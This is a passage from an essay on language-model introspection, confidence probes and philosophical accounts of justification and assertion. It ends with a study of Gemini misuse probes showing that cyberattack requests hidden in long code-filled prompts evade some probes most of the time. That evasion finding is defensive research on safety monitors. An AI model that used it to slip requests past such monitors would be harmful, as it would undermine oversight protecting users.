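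Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated concept injection with 821 concepts in two open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither model reported one in the runs without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). They correctly named the concept much less often, in at most 14% of cases for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

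Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliable access to what it was, and they count this as a form of introspection.

Their controls show that the evidence is fragile. At many layers, steering made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where the original question drew clearly more "yes" answers, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made these false claims there, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain all of its reports.

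Macar and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They found early features that respond to an injection and suppress the later features responsible for the default "no", according to *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Singh and colleagues add that a learned vector increased correct detection by about 75% on new concepts while leaving most of the computation intact. Post-training may therefore affect how readily a model reports an anomaly, separately from how well it detects one. Singh and colleagues regard the mechanism as compatible with first-order anomaly detection.

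Zou and colleagues designed a task that avoids yes-or-no replies. They gave the model a prompt containing ten labeled words and injected a vector at one of the words or at none, without changing the text. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none", and they scored only its first token. The table gives the average accuracy over six ways of labeling the words.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
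|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Random vectors of the same length did not produce good results, so a disturbance of that size was not enough by itself. But the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test, so these rates are higher than they would be for concepts in general.

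Attention heads are parallel units in the model that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. A group of 32 "gate" heads, about 3 to 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported any position. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped determine which position it reported. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the position. Redirecting the router heads' attention to another word often made the model name that word instead.

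Singh and colleagues asked for this kind of causal evidence about mechanism, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internally caused anomaly as introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues would still ask whether the heads represent a computation as such or just respond to an unusual value.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to generalize from such tasks in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences in publicly released versions of OLMo 3 32B from different stages of its training. Early in training, a linear probe identified the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's was 89.6%.

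A probe could identify the altered sentence in 37% of cases even before training began. A strong disturbance evidently leaves an easily readable trace in the network, and the model later learns to use it. To report whether a fact came from reliable recall, the model would need to use a state that may be much harder to separate from everything else. The trained model's accuracy also depended on which layer was altered, falling from 89.6% for layer 0 to 37.7% for layer 6 at the same relative strength.

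### A null result in eight models

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no comparable ability in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The study altered parts of a model's computation while it worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked the model whether anything had changed. In sham runs, the model received the same questions without an alteration. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the models' reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and a statistical test ruled out an advantage larger than 0.15 percentage points.

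In two models, a linear probe on the hidden states separated altered from sham runs with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct gave the same yes-or-no reply in every scorable run, but the confidence attached to that reply was lower after an alteration, and it separated altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

A graded output carried a signal that the chosen word didn't, as in the logic experiment where the model always answered YES. This is weak evidence of introspection, because altered processing might lower a model's confidence in any reply without the model representing the alteration. The evidence also concerns whether a researcher changed the computation, not whether an answer is correct.

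Ferrara's models were smaller than those of Lederman and Mahowald, but size can't be the whole explanation, since Zou and colleagues obtained reports from models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The studies altered different things and asked different questions. Rubin and colleagues' results show that such choices can make the same model appear able or nearly unable to report a change.

### Training a model to report, or giving it a score

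Training can largely fix models' failure to report an alteration. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned for the task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in a test with new directions. Singh and colleagues cite a similar result by Rivera and Africa, who trained Qwen2.5 32B to detect injections with 95.5% accuracy and no false positives. The untrained models therefore lacked a way to express the information, and training could provide one.

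Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models from their tests because the training may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. That objection matters for claims about what models learn without such training. An engineer who wants useful reports needs to know instead whether the trained model's report depends on the internal state it is meant to describe.

Rubin and colleagues, summarizing work by Tang and colleagues, write that models can accurately report an internal signal by using other information that correlates with it, and that training with interventions reduces this dependence. Suppose developers train a model to state its own probe score on ordinary trivia questions. The model might learn to report low scores for obscure names without using the hidden state that the probe reads. If the developers also shift that state at random and reward only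 reports that follow the shift, the model can no longer infer the right score from the names alone.

Being able to report injections doesn't by itself make a model better at reporting its reliability. Even after direct training on correctness, Xiao and colleagues' models had almost no advantage over outside models. Training with interventions on a confidence signal might make a model's reports track that signal more closely, but the reports would still contain the signal's errors.

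Engineers can also connect the probe to the output without retraining the model. Miao and Ungar built a system that uses a probe to read a model's expected accuracy, then steers the model's stated confidence toward that value. The steering happens in a separate run so that it doesn't disturb the model's work on the problem. They report that this improves calibration by a factor of 4 to 7.

A simpler option would be to print the probe's score in the prompt. Direct tests of this appear scarce, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a related design. It shows a model its own answer to each of 50 questions, with a stated probability of 20% to 95% that the answer is correct. The model has to give the answer or abstain, either without a rule or under a scoring rule with a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. Because the experimenter chooses the probability, the test separates the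 ability to act on a confidence figure from the ability to produce one. If a model abstains at a stated 60% when the threshold is 75%, but ignores the same threshold when it has to estimate the probability itself, the problem is with its estimate.

Putting a real probe score in the prompt would give the model a form of self-access, but this access would not meet Lindsey's internality criterion, because the score would reach the model as text from an outside program. The score would also be just as informative to anyone else who saw it, like the thermometer reading in Song and colleagues' example.

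## Philosophical arguments about justification and standing behind a statement

Experiments can show that an internal signal predicts errors and affects a model's output, but they can't settle whether the signal justifies anyone in believing the output, or who is responsible if the output is wrong. Philosophers have argued about both questions for decades, often using thought experiments about people who are reliable on some subject without knowing it.

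### Reliability without access

On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief, so a lucky guess doesn't count. In 1979, Alvin Goldman proposed a theory of justification called reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), its basic principle is that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. The required share of true beliefs is vague, but it is well above half and can be below 100%. Perception, memory and good reasoning count as reliable, unlike guesswork and wishful thinking.

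Good evidence doesn't justify a belief if the evidence played no part in producing it. The encyclopedia's example is Arthur, who has good grounds for a conclusion but believes it only because he hopes it is true. By the same reasoning, information that a probe can read in a model's hidden states doesn't justify the model's answer if that information didn't help produce the answer. Whether models have beliefs is as disputed as whether they have credences, but one can ask the same questions about the statements they output.

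Reliabilism is a form of externalism, the view that what justifies a belief may lie outside the believer's awareness. Access internalists hold instead that a belief is justified only if the person can become aware of what justifies it. Laurence BonJour argued for this in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day the power leads him to believe that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or feeling. A reliable process produced the belief, but BonJour judges that Norman isn't justified in holding it, because from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch.

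Keith Lehrer's 1990 case is closer to a model with a built-in probe. A surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it, which he accepts without checking a thermometer. He correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer denies that he knows it.

Goldman later replied to cases like these that people judge a belief by comparing how it was formed with mental lists of good and bad processes. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the bad list, such as extrasensory perception, so we call Norman unjustified even after hearing that his power works. This explains the intuition but doesn't show whether it is correct. Jack Lyons instead adds the requirement that a belief not based on inference must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as perception did. BonJour's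 story suggests that Norman got his power through some accident or prank, which would disqualify it. A language model's ability to answer questions came from long training, so it more plausibly passes this test than a surgically implanted device does.

Reliabilists also face the generality problem. The process that produces a belief can be described in many ways, and its reliability can depend on the description. Suppose a model answers 80% of medical questions correctly, but only 60% of those about drug interactions. Its answer about an interaction comes from a process that is 80% reliable under one description and 60% reliable under the other. A probe score adds a third description, the process of giving answers with similar scores, which may have a different accuracy. Reliabilists need a rule for choosing among these descriptions, and the probe doesn't provide one.

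### Sellars's demand on the speaker

Wilfrid Sellars (1956) argues in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* that knowledge requires more than reliability. He considers a person who says "This is green" when, and only when, she is looking at something green in normal light. Others can infer from her words that something green is there. Sellars calls this the "thermometer view" of observation. He argues that, to have knowledge, the speaker must also know that her saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green objects in such conditions.

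The demand seems to lead to a regress. To know that her reports are reliable, she needs earlier observations, but these would count as knowledge only if she had already known that her reports were reliable. Sellars replies that she needs only to remember now that those earlier cases occurred, even if she didn't know it at the time. On his view, calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing how the state works.

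This reply applies to the common objection that language models have merely learned habits with words. Sellars accepts that human knowledge also grows out of a long history of verbal habits that weren't yet knowledge, so a model's training history doesn't rule out knowledge. The test is whether the model can now justify what it outputs, including by citing evidence that statements of this kind are reliable.

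### Hila's argument about language models

Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires only a true belief produced by reliable processes, from reflective knowledge, which also requires the person to be aware of how reliable those processes are. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models have something like animal knowledge but lack reflective knowledge. They reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but they have no access to the reasons it is well founded. To get that access, they would need to represent to themselves the conditions under which they learned.

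Hila uses a mathematical example to illustrate reflective knowledge. Someone can accept that transfinite numbers exist because experts say there is a proof, or she can follow the proof and see why the conclusion holds. A model trained on correct mathematics might repeat the conclusion reliably, but Hila argues that if its training data had contained a bad proof, it would have repeated the error just as readily.

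An externalist can reply that this standard also excludes most human knowledge. Hila concedes that people outsource the vast majority of their justification. Commuters, for instance, rely on a bridge without understanding the engineering. If they know that the bridge will hold, lacking access to the reasons can't by itself show that a model doesn't know something. Hila answers that knowledge is collective. Someone in the chain must understand the reasons, and everyone else has a duty to evaluate the sources they rely on. This is a plausible account of how science and engineering work, but it makes the difference between a model and a commuter much smaller, because the commuter can ask whether the engineers are trustworthy and a model may be able to evaluate its own sources in a similar way.

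Externalists can also point to their view's long history. According to a passage from the Gifford Lectures, externalism goes back through Aquinas to Aristotle, and there were few internalists before Descartes. A view's age doesn't make it true, so this history mainly shows that internalism isn't the default.

Another problem with Hila's argument is that it combines two requirements. One definition requires reasons that serve as premises for the belief, and another requires awareness that the process behind the belief is reliable. A model can often write out good premises, though researchers may doubt that its answer depends on them. Accurate confidence signals are relevant to the second requirement, and the abstention experiments suggest that some models use such signals to decide whether to answer. "No access" is therefore too strong, although using a signal falls far short of being aware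 of one's own reliability.

Externalists and internalists would probably disagree even about a model that monitored itself perfectly. An externalist could say that reflective knowledge only requires a second layer of reliability, so a model with accurate beliefs about its own accuracy would have reflective knowledge. To an internalist, this is like giving the clairvoyant Norman a second mysterious power, one that gives him accurate beliefs about when his clairvoyance is working. If he has no reason to trust the second power either, it is hard to see how it helps.

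### Three versions of a drug warning

A pharmacist asks a model whether a patient on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, can start taking the antibiotic clarithromycin. The model correctly replies that the combination is dangerous. Clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up and can damage the muscles. A probe on the model's hidden states scores the answer 0.93. Suppose that on earlier drug questions, 93% of answers with similar scores were right.

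#### Only the engineers see the score

In this version, the engineers gain a justification that satisfies both camps. They can infer from the score and the probe's record that the answer is probably right, and they can explain that inference. The model gains no justification, because it never receives the score. The score is evidence of how reliable the process is in this case, but it doesn't make the process more reliable.

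The pharmacist also benefits only if the engineers act on what they see. Suppose 80 of every 100 answers are correct. The engineers withhold the 40 with the lowest scores, and 56 of the remaining 60 are correct. A pharmacist who believes whatever the service displays is now right 93% of the time instead of 80%. By Goldman's standard, her beliefs are better justified, even if she has never heard of the probe. An access internalist would say that she gains no justification from the filter until she learns about it.

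#### The score appears in the model's context

The engineers now put the answer and its score into a new prompt and ask the model for a final reply. If the score appears only as "0.93", the model is in much the same position as Truetemp, because it has an accurate number but no indication of where the number comes from or what it measures.

If the prompt also describes the probe's record, the model has both premises of the engineers' inference. Goldman's separate principle for inferred beliefs requires that the premises be justified and that the inference be of a kind that usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. Here the model relies on the engineers' testimony for both premises. A model that accepted any number in its prompt would accept a false 0.93 as readily as a true one, so a reliabilist would also want to know how often such prompts are accurate.

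Even an internalist could then accept that the model, if it has beliefs at all, has an accessible reason to trust its answer. But the model has this reason by testimony, and the pharmacist has the same reason if the model reports the score and explains what it means.

#### The model learns to act on the signal

In the last version, no score appears in the text. The engineers train the model to answer firmly when the internal state that the probe reads indicates a likely success, and to hedge or decline when it doesn't. For a reliabilist, this version improves the model's justification most, because the signal is now part of the process that produces its firm answers, and that process is right more often if the training works. The pharmacist also benefits, because she can learn from experience to trust firm answers more than hedged ones. The engineers have to measure the probe's accuracy again,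 since training may have changed how the signal relates to correctness.

An access internalist would see a model that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong as a more cautious version of Norman, BonJour's reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his own reliability. The model may have no way of telling why it was firm in one case and hesitant in another. Sellars would want it to recognize its own firm answers as a sign of being right. Engineers could easily train it to output "My firm answers are usually correct," but for Sellars, that sentence would express knowledge only if the model could support it with particular past cases.

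#### What the score is a reason for

In every version, the score of 0.93 supports the conclusion that this answer is probably right. Because the answer is that the two drugs interact dangerously, the score also supports believing that they do, much as an expert's word would, but it isn't a pharmacological reason for the answer.

Knowing about the enzyme differs from having the score partly in what else one can infer. Someone who knows about the enzyme can work out that itraconazole, which also blocks it, should cause the same problem, and that statins the enzyme hardly breaks down, such as pravastatin, should interact less. The score supports neither conclusion, because 0.93 would mean the same thing if it were assigned to "Canberra is the capital of Australia."

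Each reason would also be undermined by a different discovery. If the engineers found that the probe's record came from questions about unrelated drugs, they could no longer rely on the 0.93, but clarithromycin would still block the enzyme. If new research showed that the enzyme plays no part in the interaction, the explanation would fail, but the score would not change.

A pharmacist also relies on indirect support when she finds the warning in a reference book but doesn't remember the mechanism. Her justification is that the book is reliable. But the book probably names the mechanism or cites studies, so she can trace the warning to the pharmacology, whereas the score can be traced only to the probe and its track record.

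### Avowing a belief and diagnosing it

Even a model that reported its own reliability perfectly might lack something that people have when they speak for themselves. The philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two ways a person can say what she believes. She can attribute the belief to herself on the evidence, as a therapist might attribute it to her, or she can avow it, stating it as her own view of the matter. When someone asks whether she believes it will rain, she normally considers the weather rather than her own psychology.

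Heal (2004) describes how Moran separates accurate self-report from endorsement. Moran imagines a person who makes extremely reliable, psychoanalytic-style diagnoses of her own mental states without conscious thought. Her reports are accurate, but she may not endorse the states she reports, so her authority resembles the authority she could have about another person. She might say "I believe that my brother cheated me" because the diagnosis fits her behavior, even though she concludes that he didn't when she considers the facts.

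Miao and Ungar's system, which steers a model's stated confidence toward a probe's reading, would produce reports of this kind. The stated 93% might be accurate, but it would come from measuring the model rather than from weighing what is known about the drugs. Heal adds that an account based on observation can't explain why people have such access only to their own minds. Probe scores aren't limited in this way, because if the pharmacist's model received scores from a probe on another model, it could report them with the same authority.

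If Moran is right that first-person authority doesn't come from observing oneself especially well, a model could avow something even if comparisons with outside observers show that it lacks privileged access. The experiments on verbal confidence suggested that models may rate how well an answer fits the question. This is weak evidence of introspection, but avowal normally works by attending to the question instead of to oneself. To count as avowal, the answer would also have to depend on the model's reasons and change when they fail, and the model's other behavior would have to fit the answer.

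#### Moore's paradox

In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed the sentence "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." Both halves can be true, but a speaker can't sensibly assert them together, because by asserting the first half she presents herself as believing it. Moran's self-diagnoser could easily end up in this position. She might conclude that her brother is innocent by looking at the facts, and also conclude from her own behavior that she doesn't believe it.

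In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models understand the connection, using 200 statements and 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Overall, the models judged sentences like Moore's to be less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than plain contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made no important difference.

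When a character called Robin read the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it, the models accepted the sentence more often, by 53 percentage points with reasoning turned on and 40 without. This context removes the oddity, since reading a sentence aloud isn't asserting it.

The researchers then asked the models which sentences Robin could say in various situations and, in a separate question, which situation she might be in when she said them. When Robin had evidence for a claim but believed the opposite, the models answered the first question by choosing only sentences that asserted what she believed. But when they interpreted a Moorean sentence, they answered that she might say it in that same situation. The models' written reasoning often mentioned Moore and applied a rule about such sentences. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models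 learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The test shows that a model can label such sentences correctly without consistently applying the norm behind them. It doesn't directly show whether a model can vouch for its own statements, because it tests how models understand an imaginary speaker.

### Commitment and entitlement

Marsili examines an influential view in *The definition of assertion*, that to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth. The philosopher Robert Brandom gives the most detailed account of what this involves. Muhammad explains in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* that Brandom treats a conversation as a practice in which people keep score of each other's commitments and entitlements. A commitment is what a speaker is answerable for, and an entitlement is her right to make a claim. She can defend that right with reasons,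 and can lose it if the claim conflicts with her other commitments.

A speaker's commitments include consequences she hasn't thought of. A pharmacist who asserts that clarithromycin makes simvastatin dangerous is also committed to the claim that a particular patient on simvastatin shouldn't take clarithromycin without precautions. If she then approves both drugs for him without precautions, others can ask her to withdraw either the claim or the approval. What follows from a claim also depends on what else one accepts. In Brandom's example, "it's red" suggests that a raspberry is ripe and that a blackberry isn't.

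Muhammad tested whether Claude Sonnet could revise its commitments under pressure. The first prompt asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude opposed a ban, partly because such products can give lonely people "genuine comfort". A later prompt told it to suppose that long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. Claude acknowledged the conflict and wrote that the case against a ban would weaken if the harm were severe, but it never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that Claude described what a revision would involve instead of making one.

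This result comes from a single conversation, and it could also be explained by the studies being hypothetical, which made a conditional reply reasonable. A careful person might have answered the same way. Muhammad also concedes that the standard is strict, since people forget what they said and gloss over reversals. A better test would be to give the model evidence it had reason to accept, then check whether its answers to related questions also changed.

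#### A technical use of the word

Some researchers use "commitment" for something quite different, the point at which a model's preference for an answer becomes stable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write a few lines of working before a yes-or-no verdict, for example on whether the sum of four numbers was even. At each token before the verdict, they compared the model's probabilities for the two possible answers:

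δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

If the phrases for "yes" have a total probability of 0.40 and those for "no" have 0.05, δ is 2.08, which makes "yes" about 89% likely, counting only these two options. The model counted as committed from the first point at which δ favored its eventual answer by at least 2, provided that the preference never switched afterward. On average, this point came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict was readable in the text, depending on the task.

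The measure predicts what the model will output, not whether the output is true. When the model had to compare two sums, it committed to a wrong answer in eight cases, on average about 19 tokens before giving it. This kind of commitment also creates no obligation. A judge may decide long before the verdict, but she becomes answerable for her decision when she delivers it.

### Whether a language model can assert something

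If assertion involves commitment, a model can assert only if it can take on commitments. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose two requirements for assertion in *AI assertion*. The system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. The second requirement reflects their view that assertion is a social practice whose norms people enforce.

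They argue that a base model fails the first requirement. A model fine-tuned for correctness, or for staying close to its sources, may meet the first but still fails the second. Training the pharmacist's model to act on its confidence signal would strengthen the case that its firm answers have a descriptive function, but it would not make the model open to sanctions, however accurate those answers became.

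One could object that models do face penalties, because a user's complaint can lead developers to retrain them. Retraining looks like a sanction if a sanction only has to change future behavior. But if a sanction must make the speaker lose something, such as her reputation, then the company that sells the model, rather than the model, bears the loss for a wrong drug warning.

Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* distinguishes sensitivity to norms from responsibility under them. A norm-sensitive system adjusts when someone corrects it. Leighton's example is a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, apologizes when the user mentions Canberra, and may make the same mistake in the next conversation. A norm-responsible speaker recognizes that the norms apply to her. She treats the claim as her own, understands a correction as showing that she was wrong, gives reasons to defend her claim, and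 accepts the consequences.

Leighton argues that longer reasoning and stored memories don't close this gap, because they give a model more text about its earlier statements without making it treat those statements as binding. The repeated mistake is weaker evidence for this than it seems, since a person with severe amnesia might also sincerely withdraw an error and repeat it the next day. Leighton calls the gap conceptual and says better training won't close it, but limits the analysis to current systems. The distinction may well be conceptual, but whether a given system treats its statements as binding depends on how that system works.

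Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a similar conclusion from a stronger claim about the mind, that a speaker can own a commitment only if her thoughts are about something for her, not just for people who interpret them. Keshet argues that a thermometer showing the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken, and that the same holds for a language model. Keshet adds that drawing a token at random from a distribution varies the output without making the model its author. This last point is sound, but few defenders of machine assertion rely on randomness. The argument depends mainly on the claim that a model's outputs have no meaning for the model itself, which Keshet supports with older arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad that remain controversial.

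Almotahari's *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) gives a moral argument instead. Good conversation requires each party to take the other's goals into account and act accordingly, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. We owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us. We don't owe it to language models, so they can't be showing it to us, and without it they can't assert. A skeptic could deny that we always owe this respect in return. She might say that a model that reliably adjusts its answers to what a user wants to find out has the useful part of discursive respect without being owed any.

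Almotahari also mentions a distinction that fits the probe well. An informant tells us something, while an indicator, such as a clock, lets us find something out by observing it. The 0.93 makes the model a better indicator but not an informant.

### People also invent their reasons

The standard for models in these arguments is a speaker who knows why they believe things and stands by what they say, and people often fall short of it. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, then said they chose it for its quality. If invented reasons are grounds for rejecting a model's explanations, they should also be grounds for rejecting many human ones.

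This reply is strong against internalists who assume that people can usually see what their beliefs rest on. It is weaker on the question of commitment. A shopper who praises the quality of the stockings can be wrong about why she chose them and still be answerable for the claim that they are better. If someone shows her that all the pairs are identical, she has to give up that claim. Similarly, a model's explanation can still give a good reason for its answer even if it misdescribes how the model arrived at it. The enzyme is a good reason to avoid the drug combination, whatever caused the model to mention it. Whether the model is answerable for the claim remains in dispute.

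A bolder reply is that playing the right role in a conversation is enough. Leighton accepts a version of this for participation, but not for responsibility. If a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that she meant Paris, Texas, a model can correct its answer and continue the conversation. Leighton considers the model a genuine participant in the practice because its statements support some conclusions, rule out others and are revised when corrected.

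Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, extend the point to assertion. They ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers gain the same knowledge in the same way. Their example supports at least as well the conclusion that the airport or airline stands behind the announcement. If a computer announces the wrong gate, passengers complain to the airport or airline, not to the computer, and an employee making the same announcement would also be speaking mainly for someone else.

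### A deployer who answers for the statement

Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, in which a system produces the words and a human agent makes the assertion. A hospital that offers the drug service under its own name could be such an agent. Leighton and Keshet likewise leave responsibility with the people and institutions that build, deploy and use the systems.

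Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong reasons both for and against thinking that chatbots can assert, and argue that appealing to proxies doesn't resolve the conflict. One difficulty is that a spokesperson usually delivers a message her employer has approved, but the hospital hasn't seen the sentence about simvastatin before the pharmacist reads it, and may not have anticipated the question. The hospital may also have attached a notice that answers can contain errors, which looks like a refusal to stand behind any of them.

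Another option is to treat the conversation as make-believe. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a fiction that users take part in, and that people can still learn from them, much as they do from scientific instruments. This view suits the engineers, who can treat the answer as a reading and the 0.93 as a figure for its accuracy, but it leaves the pharmacist with nobody to question about the answer. Williams and Bayne also reject this solution.

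Proxy ownership is more convincing when someone accepts a definite obligation. The hospital could, for example, promise to correct every wrong answer that its service displays. If it shows 1,000 answers with a score of 0.93, it should expect about 70 to be wrong, without knowing which. The probe's record would entitle it to assert that about 93% of these answers are right. But to assert each answer individually, the hospital would need a separate defense for each, and the score is the same for all of them. A hospital pharmacist who looks up the enzyme before signing the warning can give that defense for the answer about simvastatin, and the patient's doctor can call her.

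## What an evaluator can conclude from a confidence reading

A hospital whose pharmacist can't check every answer from its model could use a confidence score to decide which ones to check first. If lower-scoring answers have been more likely to be wrong when the same model answered similar questions, the hospital can expect the same of the new answers. But it can't conclude from the ranking alone how many of the low-scoring answers will be wrong, or whether the score will work on other kinds of questions.

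### From a ranking to a decision

A confidence score can have a good AUROC on mixed questions and still be useless for the questions someone cares about. Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions and gets 95 right, then answers 100 questions about drug interactions and gets 60 right. A score that is 1 for every geography answer and 0 for every drug answer has an AUROC of 0.75 on the combined set, counting ties as half. Its AUROC on the drug answers is 0.5, so it can't help a pharmacist choose which of them to check.

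Even with a ranking that works on drug questions, the hospital needs a cutoff, and the value of a flag depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a probe flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers at two error rates.

| | 5% of answers wrong | 30% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 of 50 | 240 of 300 |
| Right answers flagged | 95 of 950 | 70 of 700 |
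| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 30% | 77% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.7% |

In general, if the probe flags a share r of wrong answers and a share f of right ones, and a share e of all answers are wrong, then

share of flags that are correct = r·e / (r·e + f·(1 − e))

The probe has the same AUROC in both columns. With the more accurate model, most flags are false alarms because there are so many right answers to flag by mistake, but the unflagged answers are also more likely to be right than the less accurate model's.

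The error rate also affects what an individual score means. Suppose a probe is well calibrated on a set of questions where the model gets 30% wrong, and it gives an answer a 50% chance of being wrong. If the model gets only 5% of the hospital's questions wrong, and the probe's scores for right answers and for wrong answers are distributed as before, an answer with the same score has about an 11% chance of being wrong.

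The probe's hit rate may change along with the model's error rate. As models improve, more of their remaining errors are ones they make consistently, which are harder for probes to detect. If the probe caught only half the errors of the model that is wrong 5% of the time, then over 1,000 answers, 25 of its 120 flags would be correct, or 21%.

### Flagging invented details in long answers

Most of the probes described so far scored short answers or single statements, but users often receive several paragraphs that mix true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details while the model is still writing.

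The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for the entities in each answer. An entity was labeled as hallucinated if the search didn't support it or found too little information to decide. The probe scored every token, and each entity received the highest score among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training the probe together with small adapters inside the model raised the AUROC to 0.90. Adapters can change what the model writes, so the researchers also tested a penalty that kept those changes small.

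At a cutoff that flagged 10% of the supported entities, the version of the probe with adapters caught 72% of the hallucinated ones. Suppose an answer contains 50 entities, five of them hallucinated. At these rates, the probe would flag about eight entities, on average 3.6 hallucinated and 4.5 supported, and would miss one or two hallucinated ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production. When they used the probe to stop answers that looked risky, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

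The labels also contain errors. A human checker agreed with the automatic labels on 84% of 50 entities. In a test on Wikipedia passages with deliberately inserted errors, the labeling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If those rates held for answers in which 10% of the entities were invented, only about 36% of the entities labeled as hallucinated would be inventions. The true share in the probe's training data may well be higher, but the reliability of a "hallucinated" label, like that of a probe's warning, depends on how common invented entities are.

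Targeting entities leaves out many dangerous mistakes. The claim that simvastatin is safe to take with clarithromycin names two real drugs and is wrong only about how they interact. The labeling system sometimes marked whole phrases when it couldn't trace an error to one entity, and the probes did well on a set of math problems, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88 for the 70B model. So the probes may detect more than invented entities, but a hospital would need to test them on false statements about real drugs.

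An evaluator would also need to test probes on answers of realistic length. Probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, no matter how many trivia examples they were trained on. Training on long answers and testing on short ones lowered AUROC by less than 0.05.

Probes also worked when each model's answers were passed through other models and the probes read those models' hidden states. This usually changed the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04, and larger models were better detectors. For errors of this kind, an observer therefore gains little from reading the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer rather than another model's, which fits the earlier comparisons with outside observers.

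### Detecting misuse in Gemini

The probes that Google has described using in its commercial models detect misuse, not factual errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. A low score from such a probe means that the prompt doesn't look like an attack, but it gives no information about whether Gemini's reply is true.

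The paper is still useful to anyone planning a correctness probe, because it shows how a probe can fail outside its training data. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then hid attack requests at the beginning, near the end or at the end of very long prompts filled with computer code. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a separate classifier that reads the prompt's text.

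| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

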